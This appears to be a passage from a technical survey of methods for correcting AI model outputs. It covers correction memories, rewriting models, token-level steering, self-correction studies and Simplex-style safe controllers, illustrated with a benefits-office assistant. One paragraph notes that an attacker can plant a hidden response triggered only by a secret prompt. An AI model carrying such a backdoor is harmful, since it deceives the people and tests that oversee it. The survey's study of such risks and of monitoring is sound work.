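SERAC, which Mitchell and co-authors published in 2022, stores corrections as text. A scope classifier, trained beforehand on examples of related and unrelated questions, estimates how likely a new question is to fall under each stored correction. If the highest estimate is above 0.5, a small second language model answers the question using the highest-scoring correction. Otherwise, the primary model answers as usual. Adding a correction requires no training, and deleting one means removing a line from the store.

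Hartvigsen and co-authors published GRACE in 2023. It stores corrections as entries attached to a single layer inside the model. Each entry has a key, which is the layer's activation on the question the model got wrong; a value, which is a learned replacement for the layer's output; and a radius. If the activation for a new question lies within the radius of the nearest key, the value replaces the layer's output. GRACE widens the radius when a nearby error needs the same answer and shrinks it when a nearby error needs a different one. The researchers applied thousands of corrections in a row. Earlier corrections hold up well as new ones are added because the entries don't overwrite one another, but a rephrased question often lands outside the radius and doesn't get the correction.

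WISE, from 2024, addresses GRACE's difficulty with paraphrased questions. Peng Wang and co-authors copy part of one layer and train only the copy, which they call a side memory. A router measures how differently the copy and the original respond to a question, and uses the copy if the difference is large enough. The side memory can learn a pattern that covers several wordings, so WISE handles paraphrases much better than GRACE. But the corrections share the same weights and begin to interfere with one another as their number grows.

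These memories and the Fisher correctors both depend on the intrinsic dimension of the model's features. Sutton, Gorban, Tyukin and others showed in 2024 that a measure of this dimension predicts how well several methods for editing language models work. When the dimension is high, a small added detector can respond to one prompt and almost nothing else. An attacker can also exploit this by planting a response that appears only for a secret prompt and that ordinary tests are unlikely to find.

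### One correction and three kinds of question

Suppose a benefits office runs an assistant that answers applicants' questions. The model has learned that a person living alone may earn up to 1,150 a month, but the limit rose to 1,300 in April. The office stores one correction, which pairs the question "What is the monthly income limit for a single person?" with the answer "1,300".

An applicant asks, "I live alone. How much can I earn and still get support?" This paraphrases the corrected question, so the answer should also be 1,300. SERAC's classifier will probably recognise it if its training included similar rewording. GRACE will miss it unless the model's activations for the two questions are close. If GRACE misses it, the applicant will get the uncorrected answer of 1,150.

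The cleaner asks, "I live alone and earn 1,240 a month. Can I apply?" Her question doesn't mention the limit, but the answer depends on it and has changed from no to yes. The scope test has to detect that the stored correction applies, and the component that answers has to compare her income with the limit. SERAC's second model can make that comparison only if it is capable enough. GRACE substitutes an output learned from a different question, so even if her question matched, the answer could be "1,300" when she needs a yes or no.

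Methods that rewrite the weights also have trouble with such consequences. In 2023, Cohen and co-authors tested whether several of these methods updated the facts that follow from an edited one. The methods often failed to do so, and simply putting the new fact into the prompt gave the best results. In the cleaner's case, the assistant would find the new limit in its store and add it to her question, and the primary model would work out the answer.

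A couple then asks about their own limit, which did not change, so their question needs no correction. It differs from the stored question by only a few words, which makes it a much harder test than a question about opening hours. Suppose the distance from the stored key is 1.2 for the couple's question and 1.8 for the paraphrase. No radius then works, because any radius large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the couple's question, and the system gives them the wrong limit. A plane could separate the two questions if they lie in different directions, but the office would need examples of both to place it.

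| Question | Right answer | What a narrow scope gives | What a wide scope risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1,300 | 1,150 | little |
| Logical consequence | yes | no | "1,300" in place of yes or no |
| The couple's limit | unchanged | the right answer | 1,300 |

The office should therefore write down the intended scope when it stores a correction. For the new limit, the scope is every decision from April onwards about a person living alone, including decisions that never mention the limit. Without the date, the system would also apply the new limit of 1,300 to an appeal against a decision made in February, when the limit was still 1,150.

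### After thousands of corrections

A memory that works with ten entries can fail with ten thousand, because each added entry is another chance for an accidental match. Suppose an unrelated question has a 0.01% chance of accidentally matching any one stored correction, independently for each entry. About 1% of unrelated questions will match at least one entry in a memory of 100, and 63% will in a memory of 10,000. To keep accidental matches at 1% with 10,000 entries, the office would need to reduce the chance of a match to one in a million per entry. The same arithmetic applies to a set of Fisher correctors if any one of them can change the decision.

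In 2025, Wanli Yang and co-authors found that editing methods with reported success rates of about 96% averaged only 38.5% when the model had to answer questions unaided. Many earlier tests had given the model the correct preceding words while it produced its answer. When the researchers applied corrections one after another, the methods failed badly after only 1,000. The 38.5% average includes methods that rewrite weights as well as those that add a memory, so it doesn't measure how well GRACE or WISE works by itself.

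In 2025, Thede and co-authors ran a larger test, using more than 500,000 questions and answers based on real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. At that scale, the specialised editing methods did worse than retrieval, which searches a store of facts and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. Retrieval takes more computation for each question because the model has to read extra text, and it fails when the search finds the wrong fact. But the facts are stored outside the model's weights, so adding one doesn't erase another.

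Designs with a trained memory have improved too. MEMOIR, also from 2025, assigns each correction to a small subset of the weights in an added module, and compares the pattern of a new question with the stored patterns to decide which corrections to use. MEMOIR reports little forgetting over thousands of sequential corrections. The office would still have to test the logical consequences of its corrections, because a method can retain every stored answer and still get the cleaner's question wrong.

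### When to use which

A Fisher corrector suits a model that chooses among a few fixed outputs and makes the same mistake repeatedly. The office using the model needs access to its internal activations, or at least enough varied input data to separate the errors from correct decisions. It should hold back some of the known errors and many correct decisions for testing, because the separation theorems can't show whether the corrector will recognise new cases. If the corrector misses the held-back errors, adding more separating planes is unlikely to help.

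The 2024 method is better when the office needs a stated error rate and can accept withholding many answers. It requires labelled errors for each output, ideally hundreds, and a caseworker or another model to handle the cases it rejects. If errors cluster in time, its bounds are no safer than those of the earlier theorems.

For a system that writes text, a memory is usually the better choice, particularly when a correction is a fact with a date. Staff can read, change and delete corrections stored as text, and the memory works with a rented model. If other answers depend on the fact, retrieving it into the prompt should be the starting point. GRACE suits the narrower case where one exact input must produce one exact output and paraphrases hardly matter, but it needs access to the model's layers.

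In the benefits office, the rise in the income limit belongs in a text memory. The misreading of monthly pay as weekly is a recurring pattern in the model's processing, and a Fisher corrector could learn it from a few dozen confirmed cases. The office doesn't need the corrector if a simple comparison with the payslip already finds those errors. As corrections accumulate, the office can also build the stable ones into the next version of the primary model and delete them from the store.

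## Revising an answer with a second model or the same one

Stored corrections cover mistakes that someone has already found. A letter to an applicant can also go wrong in ways nobody has listed, such as by leaving out the deadline for an appeal. To catch such faults, a second language model can read the finished letter and write a better one. Because this corrector produces free text, it can improve far more than a label or a stored fact, but it can also introduce new mistakes.

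### Learning to rewrite

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, train a small language model to rewrite the answers of other models. Each training example consists of a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. In the benefits office, x might be an application and the decision on it, y_o a refusal letter without an appeal deadline, and y_c the same letter with the deadline added.

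The published Aligner learned from about 27,000 questions, many of them about unsafe requests. Open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters wrote the original answers. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised these answers according to written principles, and kept the ones that already complied. Training minimises

L(φ) = −E[log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x)]

where μ_φ is the probability that the corrector, with weights φ, assigns to the corrected answer after reading the question and the original. This is ordinary supervised training with the first answer added to the input.

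The whole system could reach y_c from many different first answers y_k, so its probability of producing y_c is a sum:

π′(y_c | x) = Σ_k μ_φ(y_c | y_k, x) · π(y_k | x) ≥ μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x) · π(y_o | x)

Here π is the primary model. After taking negative logarithms, the loss of the whole system is at most the corrector's loss plus a term that depends only on the primary model. Lowering L therefore lowers an upper limit on the system's loss, and doing so doesn't require the primary model's weights. The resources needed to train the corrector also don't grow with the size of the primary model. For a primary model with 70 billion parameters, Ji and colleagues estimate that DPO, a common way of training a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, would take about 11 times the resources needed to train their 7-billion-parameter corrector.

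Ji and colleagues first train Aligner to copy answers, using triples whose "corrected" answer is the original answer, and then train it on real corrections. This warm-up improved the final results, although they found it hard to say how much copying is best.

Aligner runs on every answer and either copies or rewrites it. It has no separate trigger, so the office can't raise a threshold if Aligner changes too many good letters. The office could add a trigger by running Aligner only when a signal such as the primary model's entropy exceeds a threshold.

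### Results by primary model

Ji and colleagues tested one trained corrector on 11 primary models. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter corrector on two sets of safety questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods. The helpfulness and harmlessness figures are the share of answers a judge rated as better after correction minus the share rated as worse.

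| Primary model | Helpful, BeaverTails | Harmless, BeaverTails | Helpful, HarmfulQA | Harmless, HarmfulQA | Reliable, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.6% | 25.8% | 16.3% | 28.0% | −1.2% |
| Claude 2 | 58.4% | 30.3% | 69.4% | 42.1% | 2.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | 34.9% | 47.0% | 38.2% | 70.7% | 11.8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 51.0% | 55.9% | −1.0% | 33.6% | 3.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 19.9% | 7.4% | −5.7% | 22.1% | 1.5% |
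| Llama2-70B-Chat | 5.2% | 2.4% | −6.6% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Average of all 11 | 27.6% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 26.4% | 4.0% |

The paper's abstract gives an average helpfulness gain of 68.9%, which matches the average of two other tests, on empathy and on reasoning about dialogues. The two sets in the table average only 21.9%, so the gain depends heavily on the kind of question.

How much the corrector helps also depends on the primary model. It made Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, much less harmful. Llama2-70B-Chat already had plenty of safety training, so there was little to correct, and the corrector made its answers to one set of questions less helpful. Ji and colleagues conclude that Aligner adds no false content, but GPT-4 scored slightly lower on TruthfulQA with each of the three sizes of corrector they built. These drops are small enough to be due to chance.

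A net figure doesn't show how many corrections were harmful. The 16.3% for GPT-4 could mean that 17% of answers improved and almost none got worse, or that 58% improved and 42% got worse. An office considering such a corrector should count both the improved and the worsened answers. The primary models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of whether a small corrector can improve the writing of a 2026 model.

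### Delay and unfamiliar first answers

Aligner can't start until the primary model has finished. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a 400-token letter takes eight seconds, and the reader sees nothing in that time. The delay hardly matters for a letter sent by post, but it would annoy someone using the office's chat assistant.

The other weakness is that the corrector was trained on the mistakes of particular models, and a new primary model may make different ones. On a hard problem, a small corrector may also be less capable than the model it corrects. Some of the skill does transfer, since the corrector improved answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2, which produced none of the original answers in its training data. But those gains were in tone and safety, where a small model can recognise a better answer without being able to solve the problem itself.

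Lou, Ji and colleagues, in *Stream Aligner*, correct one sentence at a time:

1. The primary model writes the next sentence.
2. The corrector reads the question, the text so far and the new sentence, and copies or rewrites that sentence.
3. The result joins the text so far, and the primary model continues from there.

The loss is the same as Aligner's, except that the triples consist of single sentences and the corrector also reads the preceding text. A reader can see the first sentence as soon as both models have processed it. The larger primary model builds on each correction, so the corrector only has to repair the wrong step, not finish the solution.

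Results on maths problems support this. An 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 percentage points, and a 70-billion-parameter corrector raised it by only 3.6 points after 15 rounds of correction. If the corrector had supplied most of the ability, the larger one should have helped much more. In the same comparison, a 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner matched a 70-billion-parameter Aligner.

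On general questions, harmlessness kept rising as more sentences were corrected, but helpfulness eventually fell because the answers grew too long. The paper gives the largest gain in helpfulness as 41.2% in one place and 76.1% in another, so its size is uncertain. A corrector that works sentence by sentence also can't change text the reader has already seen. If a letter opens with "We have refused your application" and the mistake only becomes apparent in the calculation further down, it is too late to fix the opening.

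The Residual Alignment Model deals with both weaknesses differently. Yi Liu and co-authors describe it in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025). Importance sampling is a statistical method for drawing from one distribution when you can only draw from another. You weight each draw by its probability under the distribution you want divided by its probability under the one you have.

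Suppose the benefits model writes a blunt letter 80% of the time and a courteous one 20% of the time, and the office wants 40% and 60%. A blunt letter gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a courteous one gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. Ten typical drafts contain eight blunt letters with a total weight of 4 and two courteous ones with a total weight of 6. If the office picks one draft at random in proportion to the weights, it picks a blunt one 40% of the time.

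In the Residual Alignment Model, the primary model proposes several candidates for each token, a small language model estimates their weights, and the system picks one. This way, the reader doesn't have to wait for a complete first answer, and the small model doesn't have to interpret one written by an unfamiliar model. Liu and co-authors report better results than their baselines with two open models. The method can only choose among the primary model's candidates, so it can't add a fact that is missing from all of them.

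### Letting a larger model choose a few tokens

A small model can also borrow the missing ability from a larger one for a few tokens at a time. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, let Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, write solutions to maths problems. At every step they compare its next-token probabilities p_b with those of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, p_r:

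s_t = −Σ_y p_b(y) log p_r(y)

The score s_t is high when the small model gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under the larger model. The trigger fires if s_t exceeds a fixed threshold and is also high relative to the average of the previous 64 scores. The larger model then writes one token, and the small model continues. To set the threshold, Shen and colleagues ran the small model on 500 school maths problems and chose the value that only 3% or 5% of scores exceeded.

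The table gives averages over six sets of maths problems. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right.

| How the text was written | Tokens from the larger model | Attempts right | Problems solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Replacement at random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Replacement where the models disagree | 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
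| Replacement where the models disagree | 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Replacement where the small model is uncertain | 8% | 65.8% | 87.2% |
| Larger model alone | 100% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Replacing a well-chosen 4% of the small model's tokens helped more than replacing a random 25%. The replaced tokens were often words that set the direction of a solution, such as "so", "let" or "wait". Among the tokens the researchers could classify as planning or calculation, planning words made up 1.9% of the small model's text but 33.3% of the replacements. In one example, the larger model inserted a short check of an ambiguous sentence, and the small model then did the arithmetic correctly.

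The small model alone solved 188 of 400 problems. At the 13% level, the larger model's intervention repaired 152 of the other 212 and broke 3 that the small model had solved. These counts use the eight-attempt measure, which hides some damage. For example, a problem that went from eight correct attempts to one counts as unchanged. With a somewhat larger primary model of 1.7 billion parameters and 6% of tokens replaced, the share of correct attempts on school maths fell from 75.4% to 72.0%, even though the eight-attempt score rose.

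The disagreement trigger saves little computing, because the larger model must calculate its probabilities at every step. Shen and colleagues present it mainly as a way to study where small models fail. The version in the fifth row uses only the small model's entropy and calls the larger one on about 8% of steps. It used less computing and scored higher. Both versions need access to next-token probabilities, and the two models must share a vocabulary, which rules out many rented models.

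The evidence outside maths is more limited. On 50 graduate-level science questions, replacing 5% of tokens raised the share of correct attempts from 22.5% to 37.1%, well below the larger model's 63.2%. Replacing only 1% lowered the share to 18.8%.

### A bound on needless interventions

Most methods that steer a model during generation don't control how often they change an answer that was already good. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how often this happens. Their method uses the value V_t, the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the question and the first t tokens. The system may only pick tokens that keep this value at or above a threshold c.

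Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and values of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9. With c at 0.4, the filter removes the second token and rescales the probabilities of the other two to 0.71 and 0.29. If all three had passed, their probabilities would have stayed the same, whereas methods that reweight tokens by safety score change the probabilities even when every token is acceptable.

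An intervention is needless if the answer would have been safe anyway. Let p be the chance that the primary model answers a given question safely. Among the answers that would have been safe, the probability that the value ever drops below c is at most

(c / (1 − c)) · E[(1 − p) / p]

where the average runs over the questions behind the safe answers. The table works out this limit for two cases in which every question has the same p.

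| Threshold c | Limit if p = 0.9 | Limit if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 4.8% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 100% |

The proof tracks the quantity S_t = ((1 − V_t)/V_t) · (p/(1 − p)) as the answer grows. S starts at 1 because the value V_t starts at p. Among answers that end up safe, the average of S never rises above 1. S also can't be negative, so Ville's inequality limits the probability that S ever reaches a level k for these answers to at most 1/k. If p is 0.9 and c is 0.3, the value drops below c only if S exceeds 21, which happens for at most one safe answer in 21.

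The theorem requires the true value, which is unknown, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small network on the model's hidden states to estimate it. An inaccurate estimate can invalidate the bound. They restore a guarantee with conformal risk control, the method GUARD uses for its harm budget. They set c so that the filter would interfere with at most a chosen share α of held-out safe answers. In their tests, the actual rate stayed close to α.

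In one comparison, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5% on one dataset, from 76% to 93.5% on another and from 86% to 92.5% on a third. The settings used allowed it to intervene in 45%, 85% and 65% of safe answers respectively. An operator who wants to leave 95% of safe answers alone should expect smaller gains, because a stricter limit on needless interventions leaves less room to improve safety. An intervention may change only a few words, though, and the filtered answers stayed closer to the originals than those of competing methods. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both supplied the safety labels for training and judged the final answers, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's particular standard of safety.

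### Blocking a flagged answer or rewriting it

Once a monitor has flagged a finished answer, the system can replace it with a standard refusal or ask for a safer version. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared the two methods on a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training during later, harmless fine-tuning. Without intervention, the model gave harmful answers to 50.0% of test prompts designed to elicit them. Blocking and rewriting each reduced this to 4.2%.

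Both methods also made the system refuse more harmless requests. This over-refusal rose from 10.8% to 12.4% with blocking and to 12.0% with rewriting. The gap between the two methods would be a single prompt if the test used 250 harmless prompts, as another part of the study did. Before the harmful fine-tuning effects set in, both methods cut harmful answers from 5.8% to 2.1% and raised over-refusal from 5.2% to 6.0%.

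Across other models, blocking consistently reduced harmful answers, while rewriting worked better on some models than on others. Blocking is therefore the more dependable choice when an answer could do serious harm. However, a stricter threshold can sharply increase over-refusal even when there are few harmful answers left to catch. The benefits office has a stronger reason to rewrite, because an applicant who gets a standard refusal to answer still doesn't know whether she will be paid.

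### A supervisor that can call a slower solver

SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", separates the decision to intervene from the correction. Grady Booch, Francesca Rossi and co-authors proposed it in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021), drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of quick and deliberate thought. A fast solver proposes an answer. A supervising module then checks the solver's confidence, its record on similar problems, and the time left. The module either accepts the answer or calls a slow solver, which solves the problem from scratch.

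Suppose the fast solver takes 1 second per problem and the slow one takes 20. If the supervisor accepts 80% of the fast answers and sends the rest to the slow solver, the average time per problem is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 seconds. If it accepts fewer than 5%, using the slow solver for everything would be faster. Accepting more of the fast answers saves time but lets more errors through.

The first detailed tests had the system find its way across a grid with penalties for certain moves. Bergamaschi Ganapini and co-authors report in *Fast, Slow, and Metacognitive Thinking in AI* (2025) that the combination made better decisions with fewer resources than either solver alone. A later version uses a language model as the fast solver for graph colouring, in which linked points on a network must get different colours. Khandelwal and co-authors report in *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for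 Graph Coloring* (2024) that this version had a success rate about 17% higher than a conventional solver that searches systematically, and was about 32% faster.

In that version, the supervisor first shows the language model which linked points have the same colour and lets it try again before resorting to the slow solver. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) extends this to fixing faulty programs, with a reasoning model as the slow solver. With feedback, the fast model often matched or beat the reasoning model while taking considerably less time.

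Both tasks suit the design unusually well because a simple program can check the answer. A supervisor can list every pair of points that breaks the colouring rule, but it can't list the faults in a letter that explains a refusal badly in the same way. In the benefits office, SOFAI would work best for the income calculation, where it can check the result against the payslip.

### Asking the same model to check its answer

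The simplest corrector is the primary model itself, instructed to look for mistakes and answer again. This needs no extra training, but in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and co-authors found that it often lowered accuracy. After one round of self-review, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths fell from 75.9% to 75.1%, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

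Some earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and co-authors did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose to 84.3%. The model could often find a better answer if it had a reliable signal that its first was wrong. It couldn't reliably detect its own errors, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. The large fall on common-sense questions was also partly due to the wording of the instruction, since asking the model to find problems implies that there are some.

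Self-review has to be judged against other uses of the same computing power. In the same study, several copies of GPT-3.5 debated the maths problems and reached 83.0% accuracy after producing nine answers per problem. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

Self-review does better on qualities that are visible in the text, such as whether an explanation is missing, but it may fail to catch dangerous advice. Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with a self-critique method in which the model reviews and revises its own answer. For GPT-4, self-critique improved helpfulness by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%, while Aligner improved helpfulness by 17.5% and harmlessness by 26.9%. For Beaver-7B, a small model with safety training, self-critique made the answers 11.6% more harmful on balance.

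### Training a model to correct itself

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Kumar and co-authors at Google DeepMind, describes SCoRe, a method for training a model to correct its own answers. The model answers a problem twice, with an instruction in between to check its work. If training rewarded only the final answer, the model could learn to give its best answer first and repeat it. SCoRe therefore begins by improving the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. A second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

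The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths show where the improvement came from.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second attempt right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% |

Training only slightly raised the share of errors the model fixed, but it almost stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, which is the harm from false triggers in the break-even formula. SCoRe also changes the model's weights, and therefore its first answers. An office that wants to keep its primary model frozen would have to use the trained copy as a separate corrector.

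### What reasoning models do with a second look

Current reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and it often contains phrases such as "wait, let me check". In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and co-authors examined these checks by looking at what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a possible answer, using five sets of maths problems. This text mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely changed it. Training on examples with more reflection mainly improved the first answer.

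The later checks had some value. When Kang and co-authors stopped the models soon after a possible answer appeared, they saved 24.5% of the tokens, but accuracy fell by up to 2.9%. That trade might be acceptable in a chat assistant, but probably not in an office deciding on someone's income.

Asking a reasoning model to review its finished answer adds little, probably because the model has already done the useful checking before it answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie and co-authors, 2025) tested a range of self-correction methods and found that they helped ordinary models on complex reasoning, but that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 gained little and took much longer.

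Models also seem less likely to correct an error in their own text than the same error in someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui placed identical errors either in a model's own partial answer or in a user's message. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89%. The models could evidently fix many of the errors but tended to continue from what they had written. This fits the 2026 result from Shen and colleagues, in which a stronger model improved a weak one's work partly by inserting a pause to check.

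In Ding's 2026 data, even newer models made confident errors, giving the same wrong answer repeatedly. A pause is unlikely to help with these errors, and a second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

### Checking with tests and tools

Self-correction is much more dependable when the model receives new information between attempts, such as a failed test, a different total from a calculator, or a database record showing that a cited rule no longer exists. Chen, Lin and co-authors compared self-correction with and without such information in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023). Accuracy rose by up to 12% on tasks where the model could run tests on its program and read the results. On database queries, where it had no tests and could only explain its own code to itself, accuracy rose by 2% to 3%.

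The quality of the feedback limits how much a revision improves an answer. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson and co-authors replaced GPT-4's explanations of its failed programs with explanations by human programmers. GPT-4 then repaired more than one and a half times as many programs. The tests had already shown that the programs were wrong, but GPT-4's own explanations often failed to identify why.

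Tests also mislead if the model writes them badly, and a test based on the model's own misunderstanding of the task adds little outside information. *Reflexion* (Shinn and co-authors, 2023) had GPT-4 write its own tests, run them and try again after a failure. This raised the success rate from 80% to 91% on one set of programming tasks, HumanEval, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on another, MBPP. Programs that passed all of the model's tests were still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP.

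Asking the model "Are you sure?" is a poor check on the cleaner's application, because the model may again read 1,240 as weekly pay or change a correct figure elsewhere in the letter. Giving the model the payslip rule's result, that her yearly income is 14,880 and not 64,480, works better. The model can then revise the decision and the letter together. The office applies the rule again to the new version and sends the case to a caseworker if the figures still disagree.

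## Handing control of a machine to a simpler safe controller

If the primary model drives a machine, the corrector has to take over within a fraction of a second. A car in traffic can't pause while someone checks its next command, whereas the benefits office can hold back a letter until a caseworker has checked it. Engineers also have to trust the corrector more than the model it replaces.

The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and co-authors developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller, often a neural network, normally drives the machine. It performs well, but nobody can prove mathematically that it never causes an accident. Engineers can prove this for a second, safe controller because it does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop. A decision module passes on the advanced controller's commands while it is safe to do so and otherwise switches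 to the safe controller. In the earlier terms, the advanced controller is the primary model, the safe controller is the fallback and the decision module is the trigger.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this division saves work because the safety proof doesn't get harder as the advanced controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the proof after each update. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller itself.

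Most of the triggers described so far estimate whether an output is wrong. The decision module only has to check whether the safe controller could still keep the machine safe after the next command.

### Recoverable states

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states from recoverable ones. In their example, a car is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. Its state is allowed because it hasn't hit anything yet and so breaks no safety rule, but it isn't recoverable because no braking can prevent the crash.

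Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give an exact definition. Let f(s, a) be the machine's next state after action a in state s, and let β(s) be the action the safe controller would choose. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and for which

f(s, β(s)) is in R whenever s is in R

Once the safe controller takes over inside R, the machine stays in R. A command is recoverable if it keeps the machine in R at the next time step, and the decision module has to reject any command that isn't recoverable. If the module waits until the machine has left R, the safe controller's guarantee no longer holds.

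The range of states from which the machine can recover depends on the safe controller. A controller that can only brake may recover from fewer states than one that can also steer around an obstacle.

For a simple machine, engineers can work out the boundary of R in advance and give the decision module a formula for it. This may be impractical for a complicated machine, so the module can instead simulate the safe controller from the next state and check that the machine reaches a condition that will stay safe, such as standing still or, for an aeroplane, circling clear of obstacles. Hobbs and colleagues note that a long simulation is more sensitive to noise and model errors.

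### When a car has to start braking

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The safe controller brakes at 5 m/s², which stops the car in 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. The decision module checks the distance every 0.1 s, and between checks the advanced controller may accelerate at up to 3 m/s².

A module that switched at 40 m would sometimes switch too late. If one check finds the obstacle 40.1 m away, the advanced controller stays in charge. By the next check, the car may be moving at 20.3 m/s with 38.1 m left, and it would need 41.2 m to stop. It would hit the obstacle at about 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h.

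The module therefore has to allow for the worst the advanced controller can do before the next check. With speed v, checking interval t, acceleration a and braking b, the switch must come no later than

d = v·t + ½a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b)

before the obstacle. The first two terms are the distance the car may cover before the next check, 2.0 m here. The last is the stopping distance from the higher speed, 41.2 m. Together they make 43.2 m.

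Delay and sensor error increase this distance. In the table, each row adds one problem to those above it, and the car may keep accelerating until the brakes respond.

| Situation | Latest distance for the switch |
|---|---|
| Instant brakes and exact sensors | 43.2 m |
| Brakes respond 0.3 s late | 53.2 m |
| Speed reading up to 0.5 m/s too low | 55.5 m |
| Distance reading up to 1 m too high | 56.5 m |

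The delay matters more than the sensor errors because the car covers more ground and gains speed while it waits. But every metre added to the switching distance makes a needless intervention more likely. If the brakes respond at once and both readings are exact, a car that switches at 56.5 m stops with 16.5 m to spare, so at constant speed it could have waited another 0.8 s.

### Switching back

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off after an intervention until someone re-enabled it. This is safe, but a delivery robot would need help each time. Returning control as soon as the danger condition no longer holds avoids this, but it can make the machine switch back and forth between controllers.

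Suppose the car is 43.1 m from the obstacle, so the safe controller brakes. After 0.2 s the car has slowed to 19 m/s and is 39.2 m away, slightly more than the 39.16 m minimum for that speed. The advanced controller takes over again and accelerates. At the next check, the car is too close again and has to brake. The passengers feel braking, acceleration and braking again within about a third of a second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such rapid switching can wear out moving parts and interrupt other equipment.

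The Neural Simplex Architecture sets a stricter condition for returning control to the advanced controller than for taking it away. Phan and colleagues tried two versions of the stricter condition. In one, the system simulates the advanced controller for a set number of steps and returns control only if no new switch would occur. The other requires an extra margin of distance, and they tested it on a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting any of 12 round obstacles.

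The rover travels at up to 0.8 m/s and needs at most 0.2 m to stop. At full speed, the safe controller takes over if the next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. The advanced controller regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. This leaves at least four time steps of 0.1 s before another switch can occur.

Neural Simplex retrains the advanced controller while the safe controller is in control, so that it doesn't repeat its mistake when it takes over again. The system simulates what the advanced controller would have done and penalises commands that would lead to an unrecoverable state. Retraining means the advanced controller is no longer frozen, but an operator who wants to keep it frozen can leave out the retraining without weakening the safety guarantee.

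The safe controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the advanced controller without its safeguard from 1,000 random starting positions. It gave an unrecoverable command in 100 runs before the retraining and in 8 afterwards. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. About 71,000 retraining updates improved the controller more than ordinary training on 3 million further samples did, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover had met. But the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the figures don't measure how well the retrained controller would do on another course.

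A second experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The safe controller can only turn off the pump, because insulin can't be removed once it is in the body. It must therefore act while blood sugar is still normal if the insulin already given would later push blood sugar too low. A deliberately under-trained controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

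### Replacing the verified fallback with runtime checks

A verified safe controller can be hard to build. A single rover can brake, but 15 aircraft on crossing paths can't stop in mid-air. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose fallback controller doesn't need to be verified.

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
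2. The fallback, which may itself be a neural network, writes a plan that begins with this command and tries to end in lasting safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the machine stays safe throughout and can stay safe indefinitely afterwards, the module stores the plan and executes its first command.
4. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module discards it and continues with the last plan it stored.

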